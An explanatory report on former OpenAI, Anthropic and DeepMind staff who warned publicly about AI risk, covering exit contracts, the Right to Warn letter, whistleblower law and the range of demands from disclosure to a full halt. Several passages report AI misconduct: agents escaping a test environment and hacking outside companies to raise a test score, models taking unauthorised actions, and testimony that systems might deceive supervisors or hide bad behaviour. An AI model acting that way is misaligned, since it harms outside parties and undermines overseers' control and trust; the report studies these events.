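# Public warnings by former AI lab employees, and why few of them call for a full halt

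## The labs, the feared dangers and the range of possible demands

Since 2024, a number of former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), have warned publicly that their former employers are taking unacceptable risks. Some of them think the technology could cause human extinction. Even so, most ask only for staff to be free to speak, for outsiders to inspect the work, or for all developers to slow down together, and few want the work to stop everywhere. In the summer of 2026, opinion inside the companies shifted towards slowing down, and even chief executives began to say this might become necessary. It is therefore no longer obvious how much the critics disagree with the people they criticise.

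### The labs and what their staff fear

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, which can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on their own. Frontier labs include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI division; and Meta, which owns Facebook. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, defines a frontier model more exactly, as one whose training, including later modifications, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Any company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and a "large" one has annual revenue above $500 million, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

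Staff at these companies worry most about losing control, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can correct it or switch it off. Alignment is the work of making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. In September 2026 two safety researchers still employed at Anthropic gave a bleak account of that work, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said researchers have only methods that "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved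 alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions, but it is not eccentric. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about loss of control. There is firmer evidence of danger on a smaller scale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

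The worry grew sharply in 2026 because of two prospects, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No lab claims to have built it, but several are trying. Many staff expect labs to reach it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, so progress accelerates and leaves less time to notice mistakes. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code.

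Misuse is a separate danger, because a model that does exactly what it is asked could still help a malicious user make a weapon. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, summarised by the law firm Goodwin (2025), covers both misuse and loss of control. It refers to the risk of a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys property worth more than $1 billion. The causes it covers include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control.

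Some people also fear that AI will concentrate power, but they disagree about whose power is the danger. Willison (2026) noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of authoritarian governments building stronger models than those of the United States. Others worry about the companies. Decisions that could cost humanity control of its civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", according to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. People who mainly fear a foreign government have a reason to keep American labs ahead, while those more afraid of the labs or the machines have a reason to hold the labs back.

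### Why no lab wants to slow down alone

Marks said that commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors keep the labs from slowing down, despite their stated fears. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the same point using the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In this version, two labs must each choose between slowing down and racing. Both would rather slow together than race together. But if only one slows, it loses customers and influence, and its rival builds the dangerous system anyway. Each lab therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Countries face a similar choice, and American labs and officials fear that a slowdown at home would give China the lead.

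The model is a simplification, because labs do sometimes stop on their own for a short time. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, though OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Open-ended promises to stop have fared worse. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each saying it would stop or pause if its technology outran its safeguards. Anthropic has since removed its pledge, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

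Verification could change the labs' incentives, because a lab gives up much less by stopping if it can see that its rivals have stopped too. Several of the demands below therefore depend on who can check what.

### Six kinds of demand

The critics make six kinds of requests, and most public confusion about what insiders want comes from treating several of these kinds as one.

| Demand | What it asks | The day after it takes effect |
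|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Staff may report risks freely, or companies must publish them | Training continues as before; outsiders learn more about it |
| Oversight | Outsiders test, audit, license or regulate AI development while it continues | Training continues, but inspectors see the work and may have power to block a release |
| Pacing | Governments and labs build the technical and legal means to slow frontier development, without necessarily using them now | No lab slows; work starts on monitoring and on agreements |
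| Coordinated pause | Each developer stops or slows on condition that the others do too | The training that the agreement covers stops or slows at every participating lab |
| Conditional prohibition | Nobody may build superintelligence until stated conditions hold, such as scientific consensus on safety | Today's models stay in use; projects that could produce superintelligence become illegal |
| Full halt | All frontier AI development ends everywhere, now, with no date for resuming | Every lab in every country stops developing frontier models, though existing ones could still run |

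Bills often combine disclosure and oversight, but California's SB 53 shows that a law can require one without the other. The act, which the governor signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish information about how they govern AI and its risks, and it protects employees who report catastrophic risks, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained. An earlier version also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Without outside audits to check a company's account of itself, the public depends on that account and on whatever an employee is willing to report.

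The demand for "pacing" takes its name from *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that more than 1,200 lab employees signed in July 2026. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Its signatories want a working means of slowing AI development, and they can disagree about when to use it. Washington could grant the request in full while every lab went on training at top speed.

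A coordinated pause slows development only once its condition is met. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early scheme of this type, proposes that labs pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities in a model. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought that labs should pause in that case, so agreement in principle was never the main obstacle. A Fudan University account of a later proposal explains that a lab that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer, so labs in several countries must stop together and be able to verify one another. That condition makes the demand easier for a lab to accept, but it also means that the pause may never begin, because everyone will keep training if a single important developer refuses or is not trusted by the others. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* turns to lab employees instead of the companies. It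 proposes to survey them on whether they would publicly sign any version of a conditional pledge, as a first step towards a joint work stoppage.

A conditional prohibition is defined by the type of system it bans rather than by how rivals behave. The best-known example, a statement that the Future of Life Institute issued in October 2025, would ban superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", so a hospital or a software firm could keep using its current models. In his blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that anyone who thinks superintelligence is many years off should expect the ban to change little in the meantime. But if recursive self-improvement is close, the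 ban would soon block much of what the labs most want to do next.

The reach of a ban on superintelligence depends on how the term is defined. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to outlaw any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That bar is much lower than outperforming all humans at essentially everything, and a strict regulator might apply it to models already on sale. The ban is permanent, so it goes further than a conditional prohibition. The bill would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and the pause would bind American labs whether or not foreign labs followed. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils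 bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, though it is unlikely to pass Congress. Even this bill does not demand a full halt, because development short of superintelligence could resume under the agency's rules.

### The two statements of 2023

Insiders who spoke out later could draw on two public statements from the spring of 2023, which had warned about AI in very different ways.

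The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, though the letter gave no method of verification (Fortune, 2023). If the labs could not arrange the pause quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. In the terms above, this was a coordinated pause with a government order as the fallback. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Work on existing systems could continue, and the letter said it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general".

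By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Prominent signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the businessman Elon Musk and three research scientists at DeepMind. The heads of the leading labs did not sign, and many critics thought the proposal implausible, TIME reported. No major lab adopted it.

The second statement came on 30 May from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It makes none of the six demands. This is probably part of why people missing from the March letter could sign it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google, also signed. More than 350 people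 had signed at its release, 38 of them from DeepMind, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023). The OpenAI signatories included Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Miles Brundage, all of whom later left the company.

After May 2023, then, an employee who spoke of extinction was repeating something the chief executive had signed. Asking for a pause was more contentious. Mowshowitz, who thinks the March letter was a mistake, argues that opponents used it for years afterwards to mock anyone who raised the dangers of advanced AI, assuming they must want a pause. This is one commentator's interpretation and would be hard to test, but it fits how carefully *Pacing the Frontier* avoids the word "pause".

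### Who counts as an insider critic

An insider critic is a former employee of a frontier lab who has publicly criticised its handling of risk. Hubinger and Marks do not qualify, however blunt they are, because they are current staff. The two groups face different constraints, since current staff could lose their jobs and have to face their colleagues, while former employees may have signed contracts that forbid criticism.

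Critics are harder to count than to define, because no public register records who leaves the labs or why. Many leave for a better offer or to start their own company. Fortune (2026) described researchers moving from Google DeepMind to OpenAI and Anthropic, and others founding start-ups. One of the founders, David Silver, had signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, but that does not mean he left in protest. Most people who leave say nothing in public about risk. They may be content, bound by a contract, or worried but prefer to raise it in private, and outsiders cannot tell which.

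Some critics also go back to building AI. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an employee of Anthropic, and Schulman signed as chief scientist of another AI company, Thinking Machines. Someone like Leike is an insider critic of one lab and a current employee of another, so a careful count has to record where people worked when they spoke. Names can also be missing. 267 of the first 1,134 signatories of the July statement were anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved on the day of its release in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

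No one can therefore say what percentage of former lab employees want a full halt. The claim that few do applies only to those who have spoken publicly, and checking it means reviewing what each of them asked for.

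## The 2024 departures from OpenAI and the contracts that silenced leavers

Much of the early public record comes from six people who left OpenAI in 2024: William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Miles Brundage and Steven Adler. When they left, none of them called for a full halt or even a pause, and two made no policy demand at all. But until May 2024, OpenAI's exit contracts made criticism so expensive that outsiders could learn very little from a leaver's silence.

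Most of the six explained their worries in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI says it aims to build AGI, which would be less capable than superintelligence.

### The first resignations

Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years on its technical staff, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. That September, he told the US Senate he had resigned because he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

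Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). He wrote online that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI, according to Piper (2024) in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. At first he made no demands. He said he wanted to keep his freedom to criticise OpenAI but did not yet know what he would say, and that media attention scared him a little. By June he was demanding disclosure, and he signed an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff report risks. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*. His case shows that someone can think catastrophe more likely than not and still begin by asking for much less than a halt.

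### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Leike was its head of alignment. They co-led the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever had joined the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He then publicly expressed regret and backed Altman's return, but had mostly stayed away from the company since, Piper wrote.

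On leaving, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", but on 17 May he added that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

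Neither made any of the six demands. Leike ended by asking OpenAI's remaining employees to treat AGI with the gravity it deserved and to change the company's culture from within. He did not address this appeal to governments or rival labs. If OpenAI had done everything he asked, it would have kept building AGI but paid more attention to safety.

By the day of Leike's explanation, OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and was moving the team's work into its broader research. The company had promised the team a fifth of its computing power over four years. Alignment researchers need a lot of computing power because they test their methods by training and running large models. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received the promised amount. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for specialised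 chips, and the team's computing budget never came close to 20 per cent.

Those details came from unnamed people, but Saunders later told the Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. OpenAI might have replied that its four-year promise still had years to run, but it closed the team within a year, so nobody could find out whether the share would have risen.

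Others followed over the summer, including another co-founder, John Schulman, and the researchers Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Todor Markov. In August, Kokotajlo said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, according to *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025). The figure is a critic's count of his former colleagues and does not show how many left in protest.

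### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the former employer. Companies usually offer extra money in exchange. OpenAI instead threatened to take away equity that its employees thought they already owned.

OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay as equity, in units that entitled them to a share of the company's profits. These units vested over time, but the documents that governed them required anyone who left to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days or lose even their vested units. Employees tend to assume that a company cannot take back equity once it has vested, and few gave the condition much thought when they agreed to it on joining.

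OpenAI (2024) prepared an exit letter and a contract, called a General Release, for people who resigned. The letter restated the 60-day rule, but the contract became void if the leaver did not sign within seven days, so in practice the deadline was a week. In return for signing, the leaver kept the units that had already vested.

A leaver who signed gave up almost all legal claims against the company, including claims about retaliation and whistleblowing. The leaver also promised never to make disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and to discuss the terms only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. Anyone who broke these promises risked having to pay damages and OpenAI's legal costs, and the company could take back the equity.

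The contract did allow leavers to give information to government agencies. This exception was narrow, because much of what worried safety staff broke no law that an agency could enforce, and it didn't help anyone who wanted to warn the public.

OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign quickly, and most gave in. When one asked for another week to review the documents, a company representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity", according to Vox.

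After one man refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. It told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, which let people sell their equity in a private company. He would still own his units but might never be able to sell them. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

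### How the terms came to light, and what OpenAI changed

Because the contract was secret, the people best able to expose it were those who had refused to sign, including Kokotajlo. He expected to lose his OpenAI equity by refusing, and estimated that it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He still had to protect confidential information under the agreement he had signed on joining, but he took on no new duty when he left.

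Sutskever's and Leike's resignations then set off speculation about why former OpenAI staff said so little in public. On 17 May Piper reported that leavers faced a lifelong ban on criticising the company and could not admit that the ban existed. She also reported that Kokotajlo had confirmed giving up a large sum to leave without signing the agreement. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company said they understood this to be a change of policy.

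The next day Altman confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and said OpenAI had never used it. Business Insider reported that he wrote it was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, because he had not known about the provision and should have.

Company documents made this hard to accept in full. On 22 May Vox reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed an exit letter containing the threat. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled employees' equity. These allowed the company to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, and to decide who could sell. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which has the same date, opens with a notice that the company's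 duty to its mission of safe and beneficial AGI takes precedence over profit.

Altman's signature does not prove that he had read every clause, since chief executives sign many long documents. But Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier. That is hard to reconcile with emails from that spring, in which OpenAI representatives used the provision to hurry people into signing. OpenAI may never have taken anyone's vested units, but it had little need to, because most people signed under the threat of losing them.

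By 23 May OpenAI had changed its policy. It promised never to take away vested equity and removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. In a statement carried by Quartz, it also said it would release former employees from existing promises not to criticise it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Sutskever's agreement was reportedly mutual, so his public silence about OpenAI is weak evidence that he was content with it.

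The changes left some pressure on former employees. OpenAI said it expected them to remain able to sell their units on equal terms, but it did not promise that critics could always take part in sales. It also kept the duty to protect confidential information. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on an online forum, noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release and estimated that OpenAI had prevented hundreds of former employees from criticising it. Some people may have kept quiet after their release because the agreement had also forbidden them to mention that it existed. One former employee asked for and received permission from OpenAI's personnel department to say that the agreement had existed.

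Kokotajlo kept his equity. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that he had not expected to when he refused to sign. He said his family would have been comfortable either way because OpenAI paid very well, and that the real alternative was to take the money and donate it. He had been "very tempted". He had also considered signing and then criticising OpenAI anyway, assuming it would probably not sue. He and his wife decided to take a stand against a company that professed high ideals and demanded silence.

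The contracts partly explain the silence before May 2024, but they explain much less about why the people who did speak asked for so little. The agreement banned statements meant to damage OpenAI's reputation, and a call for every lab in the world to stop would not obviously have broken it. Confidentiality rules restrict what former employees can reveal about the company's work, but not what they can say governments should do. Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the agreement, also began by asking for disclosure.

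Other pressures are harder to see in a contract, and OpenAI's reforms of May 2024 did not address them. One researcher who had signed, and later worked on independent testing of AI models, said that the fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. In her experience, confidentiality and the labs' informal power did more to discourage criticism. A lab could become less willing to collaborate, for example, or make life harder for a critic's friends who still worked there. Many researchers also wanted to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

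### What Saunders asked the Senate to do

On 17 September 2024, Saunders testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. *Oversight of AI* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024) lists three other witnesses, including Helen Toner, who had been on the OpenAI board that removed Altman, and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher.

Saunders told the senators that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. He feared that such systems could carry out cyberattacks on their own or help someone create a new biological weapon. He said OpenAI's latest model, o1, could already help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He added that OpenAI had pioneered some of the tests that detect such abilities but had repeatedly put releasing products ahead of rigorous testing.

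His most specific allegation was about security. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him and hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An outside expert could have warned in general terms that labs were vulnerable to theft, but only someone who had worked there could say how many people were in a position to do it. People who demand disclosure want this kind of information to come out.

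He also said that developers train AI systems by rewarding them when they appear to do the right thing, which works only if the supervisor can tell whether they did. A more capable system might manipulate its supervisors, or hide bad behaviour until after release. The Superalignment team was supposed to solve this, but he said its members had to "figure it out" as they went along.

Saunders asked Congress for disclosure and oversight, two of the six kinds of demand. For disclosure, he wanted mandatory transparency from the companies, a clear point of contact in government for insiders, and legal protection for employees who used it. For oversight, he wanted outsiders to test models before and after release, with the results shared, and an independent body to supervise the industry. He praised a framework from Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, that included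 such a body.

He did not ask Congress to stop or slow development, although he said nobody knew how to make AGI safe and doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time. His proposals could still have slowed the labs, because a new overseer might have had to block a model that outside tests found too dangerous to release. Any delay would have depended on the test results and on the powers Congress gave the overseer.

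### Brundage and Adler

Brundage left in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, most recently as senior adviser on AGI readiness. He had told OpenAI's executives and board how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI. In his blog post *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he told the public that neither the world nor any frontier lab was ready. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He added that whether the labs and the world would be ready when it mattered was a separate question, which depended partly on regulation and on how safety culture developed.

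Brundage left on friendlier terms than Leike. He wanted to publish more freely, be less biased about the company, and work on problems that affected the whole industry. He had also already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do. OpenAI split up his AGI Readiness team, which Obsolete's *End of an Era* treated as a sign that the old OpenAI was gone. But Brundage was pleased that the company was investing more in safety, and said that most people who could work there should consider it, including those who would make its models more capable, provided they used their influence to push for safety. Someone who wanted frontier development to end immediately would have found it hard to give that advice.

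He asked the government for oversight. He wrote that Congress should fund the US AI Safety Institute properly, so that the government could think clearly about AI. It should also fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, so that officials would know where advanced chips went after export. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years, and wanted regulators to use their existing legal powers because new institutions would take too long to build.

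Brundage also rejected the idea that democracies should race autocracies to build AI, since racing would encourage everyone to cut corners. He hoped to study how companies could prove they were acting safely without giving away their secrets. Any coordinated pause would have to solve the same verification problem, but he was not proposing a pause.

Adler left OpenAI late in 2024 after four years there, where he led safety work on product launches and longer-term AI systems. He announced his departure on 27 January 2025 in a post that Nolan quoted. He wrote that the race to AGI was "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He said no lab had a solution to alignment, and that the faster labs raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. When he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would survive that long.

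Leike had blamed OpenAI's priorities, but Adler thought better priorities at one company would not be enough. He was describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which even a responsible lab feels pushed to race. OpenAI's reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek on the day of his post supported this view. Investors were alarmed that DeepSeek had apparently matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and Altman responded that he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases.

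Adler hoped the labs would be candid about the "real safety regs" needed to stop the race. This was a vague call for oversight. Regulations strong enough to end a race between labs and between countries might have to limit how fast anyone could develop AI, which would amount to a coordinated slowdown. He did not say whether he wanted one.

Later in 2025, Adler and Kokotajlo joined a dispute over who should control OpenAI. They were among twelve former employees who asked a federal judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune reported that they then signed an open letter about OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. The former employees accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. This accusation fits none of the six demands, since a nonprofit can train frontier models as fast as anyone else.

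### Where they went next

Leike joined Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors, before the end of May 2024 and returned to alignment research. Schulman also joined Anthropic, then moved to Thinking Machines. Markov joined Anthropic too, and continued to criticize OpenAI's leadership while there. In a declaration to the court in Musk's case, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's exit practices, according to Fortune (2025). Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence safely.

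People who believed that nobody should develop frontier AI would have had trouble justifying a move to Anthropic, because every talented researcher who joins helps the company compete to build it. Leike's decision to join suggests that he objected to how OpenAI was building AI and thought another lab could do it better.

It does not prove that he would have opposed a halt if one had been possible. A researcher may wish every lab would stop, expect none will, and conclude that alignment work is most useful inside a lab with powerful models and the chips to study them. Leike had just spent months short of chips, so this argument may have weighed heavily with him. His salary and his colleagues there may also have mattered.

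The others chose work outside the labs. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts of AI development. Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit working on AI policy. They gave up access to the newest models and some influence over colleagues, but Brundage thought he would gain credibility. He wrote that people often dismissed the industry's warnings that AI was advancing very fast as hype.

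## The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 and the laws it sought to change

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to let their staff report dangers without punishment. Disclosure was the only one of the six kinds of demand they made, and they did not ask any company to slow down.

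### The signatories' argument

The signatories began by affirming AI's potential "to deliver unprecedented benefits to humanity". They then listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to manipulation and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They pointed out that AI companies and governments had already acknowledged these risks.

The signatories objected that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. In 2024 the companies had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, and no duty to share any of it with the public. The signatories did not trust all of them to volunteer it, because companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments could supervise the companies effectively, employees were among the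 few people who could hold them to account, yet confidentiality agreements often allowed employees to raise concerns only with their employer.

This argument works whether the chance of extinction is 1 per cent or Kokotajlo's 70 per cent, which made it easier for people with very different fears to sign the same text. The signatories were also hopeful that scientists, policymakers and the public could help reduce the risks enough. People who believe that have good reason to want the facts made public, but less reason to want AI development to stop.

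### What the four principles would require

The letter's first principle would commit companies not to make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risk, and not to punish critics through their vested equity. A company would have to remove the ban from new contracts, release everyone who had already signed one, and let critics sell their equity on the same terms as everyone else. OpenAI had recently promised much of this, but it had not guaranteed that critics could take part in every future equity sale. The principle covers only "risk-related" criticism, so a company could still forbid departing employees to disparage it on other subjects.

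The signatories also wanted a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An ordinary company hotline would not be enough, since employees have to trust the company not to trace them and their reports may never reach anyone outside it. A company would probably need an outside operator or software that staff could inspect, as well as an arrangement with the bodies receiving the reports. In 2024 it was unclear which regulator would receive them, because no American agency supervised the training of frontier models.

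Another principle would commit companies to a culture of open criticism, in which staff could speak to the public as well as to the board, regulators and independent experts, so long as they protected trade secrets. An engineer could say that a lab had rushed its safety tests, for example, but could not publish its training methods. Companies would have to narrow their confidentiality rules and stop managers from punishing people who spoke. Outsiders would find a change in culture much harder to check than the wording of a contract.

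Under the most demanding principle, a company would promise not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that nobody should release more than necessary, and that staff should first try an adequate anonymous channel once one existed. Until then, they argued, staff should be free to go straight to the public. This gives companies a reason to build the channel, since they would then hear about most problems before journalists did.

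The signatories did not define when a process has failed. If an employee reports a dangerous model and the board investigates but decides to release it anyway, the employee might conclude that the process failed, while the board might think it worked as intended. Test results could also be both evidence of danger and a valuable trade secret. A lab that wanted to protect its staff could still hesitate to sign such a loosely worded promise.

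All four principles were voluntary commitments, even though the letter doubted that companies would share information voluntarily. But departing employees can check a promise to drop gag clauses by reading their own contracts, and can report any that remain. Outsiders have much more trouble checking a company's claim that its models are safe.

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous staff hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, but did not adopt the letter's four principles. The committee included many members of OpenAI's own board, as VentureBeat noted, so neither measure gave employees the independent recipient they had requested for their concerns.

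### Who signed, and who went back

Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Eight were former employees of the company in question and five still worked there.

| Employment in June 2024 | Signed by name | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formerly OpenAI | Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler | 2 | 7 |
| Currently OpenAI | None | 4 | 4 |
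| Formerly Google DeepMind | Ramana Kumar | 0 | 1 |
| Currently Google DeepMind | Neel Nanda | 0 | 1 |

Nanda, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee to sign by name. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Their anonymity is consistent with the letter's statement that some signatories feared retaliation, though they may have had other reasons.

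Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three prominent computer scientists from outside the companies, endorsed the letter. Bengio and Russell had signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause, so they were willing to support a narrower request than one they had already made. Some of the thirteen signatories may also have wanted more than the letter asked for, since a joint letter is limited to what its signatories can agree on.

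At least one Right to Warn signatory later returned to a frontier lab. Akrolsmir's copy of the list of employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 includes Ziegler as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. Nanda signed as a Google employee. The list also includes a William Saunders at Anthropic but gives no other details, so he may not be the Saunders who testified to the Senate. Other Right to Warn signatories may have returned to a lab without signing the 2026 statement, or signed it anonymously.

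Ziegler's return is consistent with the 2024 letter, since none of the four principles required anyone to stay away from the labs.

### Why whistleblower law offered little help

Whistleblower laws usually protect people from retaliation only if the wrongdoing they report is illegal. In 2024 a lab could train a model it did not know how to control, or release one after hurried tests, without breaking any law. An employee who reported this might not have been protected.

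*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no single whistleblower law that would cover such a case. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken the law, but private-sector workers lack this protection and rely on separate laws about particular kinds of misconduct. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of illegal acts.

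Sayidali and colleagues cite the OpenAI system that escaped its test environment in 2026 and reached another company's computers. If an employee had foreseen the danger and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them from being fired. The warning would have been most useful before the escape, when there was no incident yet to report.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

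In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, about the company's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They argued that the agreements were illegal. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis, and the SEC then wrote rules to stop companies from obstructing reports to it.

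They alleged that the agreements required staff to give up the rewards the SEC pays for successful tips and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already improved its exit papers.

OpenAI's exit contract allowed reports to government agencies, but the complaint also covered other contracts. A person who may legally report but has signed away any reward has less reason to take the risk. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so outsiders cannot tell from its silence whether it dismissed the complaint.

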